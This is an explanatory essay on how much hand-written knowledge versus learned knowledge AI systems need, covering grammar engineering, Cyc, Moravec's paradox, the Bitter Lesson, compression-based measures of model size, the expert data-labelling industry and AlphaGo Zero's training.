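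Most of the rules are for rare cases. In a collection of 114,000 sentences, the rule that joins a word to its complement, such as a verb to its object, applied 557,000 times. Thirty of the 300 rules applied fewer than ten times each, and the one for reading out a year, as in "January eleventh, two thousand three", applied twice. The grammar also sorts words into 1,400 types by how they behave, and 242 of these never occurred. Flickinger and Bond (2003) concluded that a grammar with broad coverage needs both very general and very idiosyncratic rules.

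Adding a rule can also make a grammar accept phrases it used to reject correctly. English speakers say "systems analyst" but not "flowers garden". The 2014 version of the grammar had no general rule allowing a plural noun to come first, so its writers listed common exceptions such as "systems" separately. The 2018 version added a general rule, which was used in 1,055 sentences of the test collection, but the rule also allows "flowers garden".

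The grammar also finds far more meanings than a reader would. Bender and Emerson (2021), in *Computational linguistics and grammar engineering*, give the example "My favorite town criers speak clearly", for which the 2018 version found 21 readings. In one, "my favorite" is something that town criers speak, perhaps a language. For the opening sentence of a news story about an ancient bone, it found 35,094 readings. Bender had once ranked the readings of a similar grammar by setting weights by hand, and found the system brittle and almost impossible to maintain. To be useful, the hand-written grammar therefore needs a learner to rank its readings, usually a statistical program trained on many sentences for which people have marked the right reading.

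Dictionaries for computers have also been slow to write. *Lexicons and grammars for language processing* (2026) reports that the FrameNet project took nine years to complete 6,100 English entries and that a French project took thirty years to reach 72,000. Marking up the grammatical structure of sentences in the Penn Treebank, a large collection of text, took three years.

Language models replaced most of this work by learning from text. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, wrote in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024) that many language models could read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer complex questions about them fairly accurately. The English Resource Grammar does not do this on its own. Linguists now use it to study the models that replaced it, a task it suits because its analyses are explicit and consistent. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text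 using formal syntactic theory* (2025) applied it to text from models such as Falcon, which was trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, and *More Aligned, Less Diverse* (2026) did the same for two generations of models.

### Cyc and the case for a large body of knowledge

Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to write down common sense. He had earlier built programs that made discoveries by following rules of thumb. They started well but made little further progress once they had exhausted the rules they were given. He concluded that an intelligent program needs to know a great deal before it can discover much.

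Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, developed this into a general argument in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*. They held that a program performs well mainly because of what it knows about its subject, and less because of clever methods of reasoning. It also needs to know about many other things, because in an unfamiliar situation it has to fall back on more general knowledge or on an analogy with a distant subject. Learning depends on knowledge too, because a learner understands new facts by connecting them with old ones. They concluded that people should write the first large body of knowledge by hand, after which the program could learn by reading and eventually do its own research.

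Turing had hoped the child machine could start nearly empty. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought an empty machine would learn far too slowly. Lenat (1995) gives examples of the facts put into Cyc: nobody can eat while asleep; a person's nose is usually visible, but the heart is not; half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Lenat thought nobody would print such facts, even in a children's encyclopaedia, because readers already know them.

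In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice as much. His labour estimate was good, since the project eventually took about 2,000 person-years. But Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) puts the number of rules at 30 million, 120 times Lenat's minimum, and the cost at 200 million dollars. Even with that many rules, Cyc did not have the general competence Lenat had promised. According to Liu, Lenat repeatedly predicted that Cyc was about to start learning by itself, but it never did.

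Cyc found some customers. In 2016 MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that Cyc's owners considered it ready for commercial use. Liu finds no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc, but complains that the company's secrecy made it hard for outsiders to check. Wolfram, in *Logic, Math and AI*, calls the project "a magnificent experiment" that showed that representing the world takes more than logic. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, is more sympathetic to the original goal and argues that someone still has to get machines to represent common sense and reason about it.

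The failure is evidence against writing the knowledge by hand, but much weaker evidence against the idea that intelligence needs a lot of knowledge, since language models also know a great deal. Lenat was also wrong to expect that a reader couldn't learn facts that weren't printed. Writers rarely mention that people have to be awake to eat, but they often describe people getting up and then having breakfast, and almost never describe people eating while asleep. A program that learns to predict such stories can learn the connection without ever reading the rule.

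### Everyday psychology in 1,400 axioms

Andrew Gordon and Jerry Hobbs, of the University of Southern California, worked on a smaller part of common sense, the beliefs that people use to understand one another. In *Formalizations of Commonsense Psychology* (Gordon and Hobbs, 2004), they wrote that researchers had made great progress in formalising reasoning about physical systems, but that theories of people were still largely limited to simple notions of belief and intention.

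They first needed to know which concepts to cover. USC Viterbi's *Everything a Computer Wanted to Know About Humans* (2017) describes how Gordon collected 372 strategies from ten fields, including politics, personal relationships and artistic performance, and interviewed experts in each. Writing the strategies in a controlled vocabulary took about 1,000 terms. Although the fields were so different, two-thirds of the terms were for psychological concepts such as goals, plans and memory.

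Gordon and Hobbs then defined the concepts in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about all or some of the things in a domain. They had begun with a theory of memory by 2003 and published the whole set in a 2017 book. The book has 1,400 axioms, in 29 theories of psychology and 16 background theories on subjects such as time, causes and scales. The background theories were necessary because social concepts depend on many others. In *Axiomatizing Complex Concepts from Fundamentals*, for example, Hobbs and Gordon had to define causality and what it means for one thing to be more serious than another before they could define a "serious threat".

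This is a small theory for over a decade of work. If each axiom took 200 characters, the 1,400 axioms would take up about 2.2 million bits, or about 0.2% of Turing's billion. But the axioms mostly define what goals, plans and threats are. A program would need much more knowledge to work out what a particular person wants at a given time.

### A guest says it is getting late

Suppose a dinner guest looks at the clock and says, "It's getting late." The host infers that the guest wants to leave. As a rule, this is

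$$\text{guest}(x)\wedge\text{says-late}(x)\rightarrow\text{wants-to-leave}(x).$$

The rule often gives the wrong answer, as in the following circumstances.

| Circumstance | Better inference |
|---|---|
| Another guest has still not arrived | The speaker is worried about that guest |
| The host's small child is still up | The speaker thinks the child should be in bed |
| The last train has gone | The speaker hopes to stay the night |
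| The host has just asked the time | The speaker is answering the question |
| It is two in the afternoon | The speaker is joking |

Ordinary first-order logic can't correct the rule when one of these facts turns up, because in that logic a new fact never cancels an old conclusion. The usual repair is to add a condition that nothing abnormal is going on, and to list what counts as abnormal separately:

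$$\text{guest}(x)\wedge\text{says-late}(x)\wedge\neg\text{abnormal}(x)\rightarrow\text{wants-to-leave}(x).$$

Such reasoning, in which conclusions can be withdrawn, is called defeasible. It is common enough in everyday psychology that Hobbs lists a theory of defeasibility among the sixteen background theories.

The exceptions have exceptions too. The last train matters only if the guest came by train, lives too far to walk and doesn't want to pay for a taxi. Exceptions also combine. If the last train has gone and another guest is missing, the speaker may be wondering whether the missing guest is stranded. Five circumstances that can each be true or false make 32 combinations, and twenty make over a million. A rule-writer doesn't need a separate rule for every combination, but has to find the ones where the circumstances affect one another.

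There may be a much shorter way to write the rule and its exceptions. People usually mention things that are relevant to what they want, so a program could look for the goal that best explains a remark, given everything else it knows. That one principle covers every row of the table. The program would still have to know about trains, bedtimes and jokes, and the search for the best explanation might be slow. But it might not need to list the exceptions, which multiplied because of how we chose to write the rule.

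Current language models usually make sense of a scene like this from a short written description, although nobody wrote them a rule about guests and clocks. People disagree about what this ability involves. In Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton says such models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel thinks that predicting so much human text requires a model of the world.

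### Moravec's paradox

The LessWrong commenter's list of hard skills resembles an older observation by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Our senses and movements have evolved for up to a billion years, so we are extremely good at seeing and walking and hardly notice the difficulty. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, and we find it hard because we are still bad at it. According to *Moravec's paradox*, Marvin Minsky instead emphasised conscious awareness, arguing that the hardest skills to reverse-engineer are those we perform without it. Programmers can ask a chess player to explain a move,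 but they can't learn about face recognition this way because people can't report how they recognise faces.

Erdil thinks Moravec's explanation is partly right, but that a skill's age doesn't fully explain why it is hard to automate. Basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil therefore adds the condition that natural selection must have strongly favoured improvements in the skill. Better communication brings little advantage when everyone else communicates badly, whereas better eyesight helps at once. Heavily optimised skills also vary little from person to person, which makes them look easy. One mathematician may be ten times as productive as another, but nobody digests food ten times as efficiently as someone else. On this basis Erdil expected AI to automate mathematics and programming before plumbing and surgery, and progress since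 2024 has largely matched that prediction.

Narayanan rejects Moravec's paradox because nobody has tested it. A proper test would require sampling from all tasks, rating how hard each is for people and for computers, and plotting the results. Researchers have instead looked at the tasks that interest them, and pay little attention to those that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. Leaving these out makes it seem that whatever is easy for people is hard for machines. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* similarly argues that difficulty for people and difficulty for machines are poorly aligned, not opposite.

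Narayanan also disputes the claim that reasoning was ever easy for computers. Moravec had in mind programs like STRIPS, which planned how to stack blocks. These programs worked in small worlds with a complete set of rules but failed elsewhere, because reasoning about open-ended situations requires common sense.

This is a good reason not to use the paradox for forecasting. Vision was a standard example until about 2012, and people stopped mentioning it once learned networks worked. But the selection of tasks doesn't explain why decades of hand-coding produced such poor machine vision. Minsky's point explains both that failure and why the problem became easier when programmers no longer had to describe how they see.

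### The Bitter Lesson and Brooks's reply

Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concludes from this history that when researchers build their own knowledge into a system, it helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off. In his account, as computing gets cheaper, a method that relies on search or learning overtakes the system by using much more computation. The computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Much the same happened in Go twenty years later, once researchers combined search with learning from self-play.

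*The Bitter Lesson* is about computation and makes no definite claim about program length, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that general intelligence is simple. Sutton's criterion is whether a method keeps improving as it gets more computing power, and a program of 300 or 300,000 lines may or may not meet it. AIXItl, for example, is short and general, but each doubling of computing power lets it consider programs only one bit longer.

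Sutton also describes the contents of minds as "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and thinks builders should put in only the methods for discovering them. This fits the earlier point that a short learning program can produce a long trained system if the data supply the extra information.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that learning moves human work elsewhere rather than removing it. People designed convolutional networks to recognise an object anywhere in the picture, and without this design, training would need many orders of magnitude more computing. People also choose the architecture for each new problem, and collect and label the training data. Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to leave this work out when counting what a system needed.

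Brooks adds that current networks make mistakes because they lack built-in abilities such as colour constancy, which lets people see a red sign as red in almost any light. One network designed for autonomous driving mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Brooks thought no person would do that, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. Energy use is also a concern, since self-driving cars used about 2,500 watts for computing, compared with 20 for a human brain. Brooks would judge every approach by the total resources it uses, including human ingenuity and electricity.

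Brooks is right that we should count the work on architecture and data, but hand-coding takes more. People have to build in the assumption that objects can appear anywhere in a picture only once, because it helps with dogs, cups and road signs, while a rule about the edges of a cylinder helps only with cylinders. The first reader to comment on Brooks's post thought that learned filters had beaten SIFT, but that it was still worth building in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. The reader admitted that it was not obvious how to do that.

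### Do language models count as general learning?

*Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* (Buchanan, 2026) lists language processing among the evidence that Sutton was right. Sutton is less sure. In the interview with Patel, he agrees that language models use massive computation, but says they are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which may run out of text. That would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

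Sutton uses "experience" to mean trying an action and seeing what happens. A language model is trained on what a person wrote next, which gives it something to imitate but no information about whether the result was good. Patel replied that a model trained on text could be a starting point for learning from experience, and pointed to models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad after further training with rewards. Sutton answered that mathematics is about computing consequences, while the physical world has to be learned. He accepted that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle, but said that in practice researchers had always become locked into using it.

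Sutton has since founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about the company, Sutton estimates that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. Sutton and Javed also defend a "big world hypothesis", the view that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and it has to keep learning.

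Language models learn from text, nearly all of which people wrote for one another. Unlike with Cyc's hand-coded rules, the learner has to extract the facts for itself. Still, millions of people first had to put their knowledge into words. The success of language models therefore shows that a learner given such text can replace hand-written rules for language and much of social reasoning, but not that it could learn the same skills from a camera and a microphone.

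### Hard to put into words, or long?

The history so far is mostly evidence about how much effort hand-coding takes. It doesn't show that vision and social reasoning need very long programs, because people can find something hard to put into words even if a short description of it exists.

Riding a bicycle is an example that the philosopher Michael Polanyi used. Most cyclists can't explain how they stay up. Part of the answer is that they steer into a curve that balances their lean. If *v* is the speed, θ the angle of lean, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *r* the radius of the curve, then in a steady turn

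$$\frac{1}{r}=\frac{g\tan\theta}{v^{2}}.$$

A cyclist who leans 10° at 5 metres a second has to ride a curve with a radius of about 14 metres. At twice the speed and the same lean, the radius is about 58 metres. The rule relating lean, speed and radius can be written on one line, and cyclists follow it every day without knowing it.

A task can also be easy but require a long program. Anyone can read out a telephone directory, but no short program produces all the numbers. The lexicon of the English Resource Grammar is partly like this. Recording which of 1,400 types each of 45,000 words belongs to takes about 10.5 bits a word, or some 470,000 bits, more than six times the length of a few hundred lines of C. Regularities would reduce the total, since words with similar meanings often behave alike. But much of a language is arbitrary, starting with which sounds go with which meanings, and no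 general principle could generate it. This arbitrariness is a good reason to believe that the shortest description of a language is long, regardless of how many years the grammar took to write.

By 2000 the grammar's writers had produced 45,000 lines in eleven person-years, or about 16 lines per working day. Copestake and Flickinger explain that writing a grammar is difficult because it models something nobody understands well, so the writers often had to redesign large parts. Most of their time must have gone into finding out what the rules were.

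We can infer even less about length from Cyc's 30 million rules. Cyc never had common sense, so its size is not an upper limit on the length of a program that does. Its size is not a lower limit either, because a different program might do better with far fewer rules. The learners that replaced hand-coded systems give more useful upper limits, because they can do much of what those systems could not, and we can count the bits in their code and weights.

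## Measured sizes of code, weights and training data

When a learned system replaces an older program, we can sometimes compare their sizes directly. In the most quoted comparison, Jeff Dean of Google reported that 500 lines of code had replaced 500,000 in Google Translate, according to O'Reilly's *What machine learning means for software development*. At thirty characters a line, the code shrank from 120 million bits to 120,000.

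Google's own documents confirm that a neural network replaced the older translation system, but not the thousand-fold reduction in lines of code, which rests on Dean's reported remark. Google Research's *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* announced that a neural network had taken over all Chinese-to-English translation in the company's apps, about 18 million translations a day. Schuster (2017), in *Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google*, contrasted the old system's "lots of individual pieces" with one network that learns the whole task.

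The remark also makes the learner look shorter than it was. The 500 lines call TensorFlow, Google's library for building neural networks, which is far longer than they are. The old system was a phrase-based translator, which learns from translated documents which phrases correspond, rather than a collection of grammar rules, so the comparison is between an elaborate learner and a simpler one.

Schuster's talk gives better evidence that the new code was general. Other teams at Google used the same code for answering questions, summarising and dialogue. A single network could also handle several languages if each input began with a marker for the target language. One such network translated from Portuguese to Spanish without training on any Portuguese–Spanish pairs. But a typical training run took a week on about 100 graphics processors and went through some 300 million pairs of sentences.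 If a pair has 200 characters, the pairs come to 480 billion bits, or 4,000 times the length of the old code.

### Stockfish and Tesla

Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, is a cleaner case because its developers removed one component and could test the program with and without it. The program searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions with an evaluation function. Experts originally wrote this function by hand, using chess concepts. In 2020 the developers added a neural network to score positions, and they later deleted the hand-written function. According to Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation*, the deleted function made up roughly 25% of the code.

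In three tests of 100,000 games each, the shortened program scored between 49.7% and 49.8% against the version that still had the function, a loss of about two rating points. By then the program used the function only in positions where one side was far ahead in material, so the tests measure only the function's small remaining contribution.

The developers still supply chess knowledge in other ways. The network in Stockfish 18 has extra inputs that show which pieces are under threat, and the one in Stockfish 19 has new inputs for pairs of pawns. Stockfish's first network learned from the evaluations of millions of positions, according to the developers' announcement. Stockfish had only the hand-written function at the time, so the network could learn some of the expert knowledge in the code it later replaced. The current network trains on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong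 network from another chess program, Leela.

While streaming a test drive, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that version 11 of the company's driving software had over 300,000 lines of C++ for explicit control and that version 12 had "basically none of that" (Kothari, 2023, *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*). This is a company's claim about its own product, and Musk did not give the size of the neural network.

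Musk also said that no line of code told the car to stop at a stop sign. The car had learned from videos of human drivers, and Tesla's data suggested that only 0.5% of them stop completely. Regulators insisted on a full stop, so Tesla specially trained the system to obey the sign. During the drive, the car still slowed at one sign without stopping. The rule was no longer in the code, but people still had to notice that it was missing and add it through the training data.

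### A language model in 200 lines

The Google and Tesla counts leave out libraries and other supporting software. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, avoids this problem in *microgpt* (2026), a single file of 200 lines of Python that builds a small transformer, trains it and generates text with it. The file uses no outside libraries for machine learning. Karpathy describes it as the full algorithm and adds that "everything else is just efficiency".

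The example network in The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026) has 4,192 weights and learns to invent names using a list of 32,000 examples. It trains on one name at each of 1,000 steps, predicting it character by character. Its prediction loss falls from 4.75 bits per character, equivalent to choosing among 27 equally likely symbols (the 26 letters and a marker for the beginning or end of a name), to 3.4 bits, equivalent to choosing among about 11.

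A complete learner of the kind behind today's language models fits in a few hundred lines, which strongly supports the LessWrong commenter on the length of the code. But "efficiency" covers everything needed to train a large model in a reasonable time, and the 200 lines produce only plausible names without more data and computing.

The next table compares microgpt with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights that DeepMind trained in 2022 on about 1.4 trillion tokens. The estimates use 30 characters per line of code, seven per name (including the line break) and four per token. Python stores each microgpt weight in 64 bits, but 16 bits are enough for each Chinchilla weight.

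| Part | microgpt, in bits | Chinchilla, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | 48,000 | Not published |
| Training data | 56,000 (1,000 names) | 45 trillion |
| Weights | 268,000 | 1.1 trillion |

The full list of names takes about 1.8 million bits, but the 1,000 steps use only a small part of it. Chinchilla's training data are about 40 times as long as its weights. Even if its code were a million lines long, or 240 million bits, it would be less than a thousandth as long as the weights.

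### Where the trained system's bits come from

Microgpt's weights take up more space than its code and training names together, yet anyone can reproduce them from the code, the names and a six-bit random seed. The seed is a number that determines all the program's "random" choices. *How a GPT Works Line by Line* explains that Karpathy fixed it at 42, so everyone who runs the file gets the same result.

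The same reasoning gave the earlier limit on a trained system's complexity. If we count the seed separately, and call the training code *A*, the data *D*, the seed *s* and the trained system *w*, the limit becomes

$$K(w)\le \ell(A)+\ell(D)+\ell(s)+c.$$

The constant *c* covers an interpreter for the programming language and a short routine that runs the training. The program must also record the length of each part to mark where it ends. These records grow very slowly with the data, and about 90 bits are enough for Chinchilla's 45 trillion bits. The inequality also assumes that training gives the same result every time. On large clusters it may not, because the processors can add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding. A description would then have to fix or record the order.

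For microgpt, the right-hand side is about 104,000 bits plus the constant, well under half the length of the weights as Python stores them. A general compression program would be unlikely to achieve this saving, because it would have to recover the training run that produced the weights. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tried two standard compressors on a transformer's 38 million weights, and the files shrank only to 92% and 89% of their original size.

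If the data have a shorter description, we can replace ℓ(*D*) with *K*(*D*). A hundred billion chess positions, at about 150 bits each, would take 15 trillion bits to list. If chess programs generated the positions by playing games, the programs' code and seeds could be far shorter than that list.

No known short program produces the text of the internet, so the data term stays large for a language model. The training data contains much of the specialised knowledge that Cyc's staff tried to type in by hand, and a count of lines of code omits this data.

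*Deep Learning is Eating Software* (Warden, 2017) describes the same change from a programmer's point of view. Pete Warden, then at Google, wrote that the developer has to become a teacher and "a curator of training data", which takes less programming skill than before but still requires deep knowledge of the subject. One reader replied that their team had no suitable data and would not start collecting any until the product was in use. O'Reilly makes a similar point about billing, where a few business rules are easy to write down but it is hard to imagine collecting the data to learn them from. So learning doesn't always take less work, even when the learner's code is short.

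### Two ways to charge for a trained model

The inequality gives only an upper limit on how much a trained system contains. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) measured this more closely by finding how few bits one person needs to send a set of labels to another. Alice and Bob have the same pictures, but only Alice knows what each one shows. They can use a neural network to shorten the message, because a label to which the network gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to send. With ten equally likely labels, each takes 3.32 bits, but a correct label to which the network gives a probability of 99% takes only 0.015 bits.

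Bob needs the network too. Alice can train it and send the weights, followed by whatever bits Bob needs to correct its predictions. Or they can avoid sending the weights at all, by coding the data as the network learns:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the training code and the random seed.
2. Alice sends the first few labels without compression.
3. Both train the same network on the labels sent so far.
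4. Alice uses the network's predictions to shorten the next batch of labels, and Bob uses the same predictions to decode it.
5. They return to step 3 until Bob has every label.

If *x*_i is the *i*th picture, *y*_i is its label and *p*_i is the network available when Alice sends that label, the message has a length of

$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log_2 p_i(y_i\mid x_i).$$

Blier and Ollivier compared the methods on two standard collections, MNIST, with 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, with 50,000 small photographs.

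| Method | Digits, in bits | Photographs, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Labels without a network | 199,000 | 166,000 |
| Weights at 32 bits each | More than 8.6 million | More than 428 million |
| Weights after special compression | More than 400,000 | More than 14 million |
| Coding while learning | 4,100 | 45,300 |

Sending the weights takes far more bits than it saves. By that measure, a network that recognises photographs is thousands of times as complicated as the list of answers it learned from. Coding the answers while the network learns gives a message shorter than the list, because each network learned to predict well after relatively few examples. These networks were right on 99.5% of new digits and 93.3% of new photographs. For the photographs, the number of bits needed per label fell below 3.32 after about 1,000 pictures, but it took 5,000 for the bits saved to make up for the extra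 bits used by the network's bad early guesses.

These figures leave out the training code, since Alice and Bob agree on it in advance. If we add 72,000 bits for it, the digits take 76,100 bits and the photographs 117,300, both still fewer than the plain lists take. We would also have to count any libraries the code uses, so a collection this small can't show that the whole learner saves more bits than it takes to describe.

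How to count the size of the weights depends on the question. Anyone storing or running the finished system has to store its weights, so their size matters. But someone estimating how much people would have had to write by hand should not count every bit of every weight as knowledge, because training determined most of those bits without anyone having to choose them. In an experiment that Blier and Ollivier cite, researchers let a network's weights change only along 290 randomly chosen directions, and the network still classified 90% of the digits correctly. A seed can regenerate the directions, so 290 32-bit numbers, or 9,280 bits, were enough to describe what training had done.

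### Language models as file compressors

Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind used language models to compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia. The procedure is the same as Alice's, except that the model predicts text instead of labels and is already trained when compression starts. The table shows each compressed size as a percentage of the original. LZMA2 is the method used in the file-compression program 7-Zip.

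| Compressor | Without the weights | With the weights |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Transformer with 3.2 million weights | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Chinchilla with 70 billion weights | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

Chinchilla compresses the text far better than the others if we don't count its weights. The weights take 140 billion bytes, and including them makes the compressed file 140 times as large as the original. The small transformer does best when weights are counted, helped by having trained on the first tenth of the same text. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia too, so it may have memorised some of the passages.

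The model also did well on files it was not built for. It reduced fragments of photographs to 43.4% of their original size according to the paper's abstract, or 48.0% according to its main table, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG. For recorded speech, the two figures were 16.4% and 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. These figures exclude the size of the model's weights. The results suggest that the model learned from text some ways of picking up patterns in other data, which a count of facts would not include.

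A billion bytes of Wikipedia is too little text for Chinchilla's better compression to offset the size of its weights. Chinchilla saves 14.7 percentage points compared with LZMA2, so the saving would equal the size of the weights after about 950 billion bytes of similar text. Its training set was about 5.6 trillion bytes. If all of that compressed as well as Wikipedia, the compressed text would take up 8.3% of the original size and the weights another 2.5%, for a total of 10.8%, which is less than half of LZMA2's 23%. Even with its weights counted, the model could therefore be quite a good description of its training set.

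Training the model while compressing the data would mean counting the size of the training code instead of the weights, as Delétang and colleagues note. But both sender and receiver would have to train the model, which takes too much computation at Chinchilla's size. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) also scores language models by how well they compress text, and it doesn't count the size of the weights. Leaving out the weights is reasonable for ranking models by their predictions, but the scores don't measure how simple the models are.

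### How many bits does a weight hold?

Chinchilla stores each weight in 16 bits, but much less than this may come from the text. We can estimate the amount with the loss-curve method that Finzi and colleagues used for epiplexity. In Alice and Bob's terms, the message pays for both the data and the trained network, as *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) points out, and *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) splits the total in the same way. Subtracting what the data would have cost with the finished network leaves the network's share:

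$$K(\text{network})\approx L-\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log_2 p_{\text{final}}(y_i\mid x_i).$$

The 1,000 names used to train microgpt have about 7,000 characters, counting the end of each name as one. During training, the loss fell by about 1.34 bits per character. By this measure, the network learned at most about 9,400 bits, or 2.2 for each of its 4,192 weights. The true figure is lower, because the loss fell gradually and the network would have reached that limit only if the whole fall had come at the last step.

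Finzi and colleagues estimate about 90 billion bits for a trillion tokens of text. If a model of Chinchilla's size had learned all of them, each weight would hold 1.3 bits on average. These bits include spelling, grammar and style as well as facts. A date of birth within a given century takes about 15 bits to specify, so at this rate a model would need about a dozen weights just to store each date.

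Both figures are rough, and different ways of training could store information more or less densely. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives the loss-curve method some mathematical support. Its main theorem is that the extra bits needed to encode the data while learning set an upper limit on the description length of the trained weights. That length is relative to the weights the training method tends to produce, so someone without the method would need a longer description.

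### Paying experts to write training data

Besides using existing text, AI companies now pay experts to write examples, grade answers and design tasks. Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, hires lawyers, doctors, writers and people with doctorates for this work. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports, from a financial document seen by the news site The Information, that Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 614 million dollars, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models (large general-purpose models), and Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to the experts.

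That comes to roughly 410 million dollars for experts in six months. At an average of 100 dollars an hour, it would pay for 4.1 million hours, or about 2,000 person-years. A single supplier would then have provided as much labour in half a year as Cyc used in its entire history. Lower pay would mean more hours. *Feeding the machine*, an article about the industry, mentions work at Surge, a competitor, for around 30 dollars an hour.

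Surge reportedly took in more than $1 billion in 2024. Estimates of revenue that year for Scale AI, another supplier, range from $870 million in *Feeding the machine* to over $1.4 billion from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cited a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms.

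A growing share of the work goes into training environments. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a website, with tasks for the model to attempt and a verifier, which is a program or a set of criteria that checks the result. According to 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the Chinese data industry, demand has moved from simple labels to tasks, environments and verifiers. The report gives prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for one record of a user's behaviour and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of work. An order for 10,000 of the cheaper records would cost 10 to 30 million yuan.

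In 2025, Shafaq News relayed a TechCrunch report that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than a billion dollars on environments over the following year. Building the environments also takes a lot of routine programming. SemiAnalysis gives the example of copying existing websites so that models can practise using them. Laboratories often outsource this work because it is slow.

### Is this hand-coding in another form?

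Brendan Foody runs Mercor, a company that sells this work. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), he announced that Mercor had raised 750 million dollars and wrote that demand for "specialized, domain-specific knowledge" grows as models become more capable. He has an obvious interest in this being true, but the claim fits Brooks's argument that learning moves human work elsewhere.

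茄子 reports that some researchers expect environments to replace human feedback in some settings, because a model can practise a task without a person judging every attempt. Building an environment also differs from writing a traditional program. To automate a company's invoice payments, a programmer working by hand has to write the steps for finding each invoice, matching it to an order and entering the amount. The builder of an environment copies the accounting system and writes a check that the right supplier received the right sum. The model has to find the steps itself, and it may find some that the builder never thought of.

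Other tasks are closer to hand-coding. A lawyer who grades a model's memo might list a dozen points a good answer must cover. This list is specialised knowledge written as rules, and a different kind of memo needs a new list. People also make mistakes when they write such checks. 硅星人 reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and that 59.4% of the 138 problems in one review had substantial flaws.

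How labs use an environment matters too. They can save a model's successful attempts as examples for later models to imitate, or reward the model for succeeding and let it work out its own methods. Epoch AI asked the founder of a company that builds environments how much customers use each approach, and the founder thought this would be "pretty hard to answer".

As with hand-coded vision, the most important factor is how far the work carries over to other tasks. If practice on a thousand office tasks also makes a model better at tasks for which nobody built an environment, the human work per skill falls as the number of skills grows. If laboratories instead have to commission new tasks for every profession, they are again entering knowledge one domain at a time. We can't tell which is happening from the sales figures, since a laboratory might buy more data either because each purchase helps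 with many tasks or because it helps with only one.

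## Experiments that remove or add built-in knowledge

Controlled experiments can test this more directly than sales figures can. Researchers keep the task the same, change how much knowledge they build into the learner, and measure its performance and how much extra data or computing it needs. The best-known such experiments began with the board game Go, in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid.

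### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind's AlphaGo had one neural network to suggest moves and another to estimate who was winning. It combined them with Monte-Carlo tree search, the planning method that Veness and colleagues used. The move-suggesting network first learned by predicting the moves of human experts. People also designed some of the input features and a fast way of playing a position out to the end. In March 2016, the version called AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one.

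The next published version, AlphaGo Zero, had no human games, hand-designed features or fast play-outs. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it learned:

1. Start with a single network whose weights are random.
2. In each position, use the network to guide a tree search. The search gives better move probabilities than the network alone.
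3. Play the game to the end with these moves, and record each position, the search's probabilities and the winner.
4. Adjust the weights so that the network predicts the search's probabilities and the winner more accurately. Return to step 2.

Let *z* be the result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), *v* the network's prediction of it, π_a the search's probability for move *a*, and *p*_a the network's. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training minimises

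$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a.$$

The first term is large when the network misjudges the winner, and the second is large when the network gives low probability to moves that the search favours.

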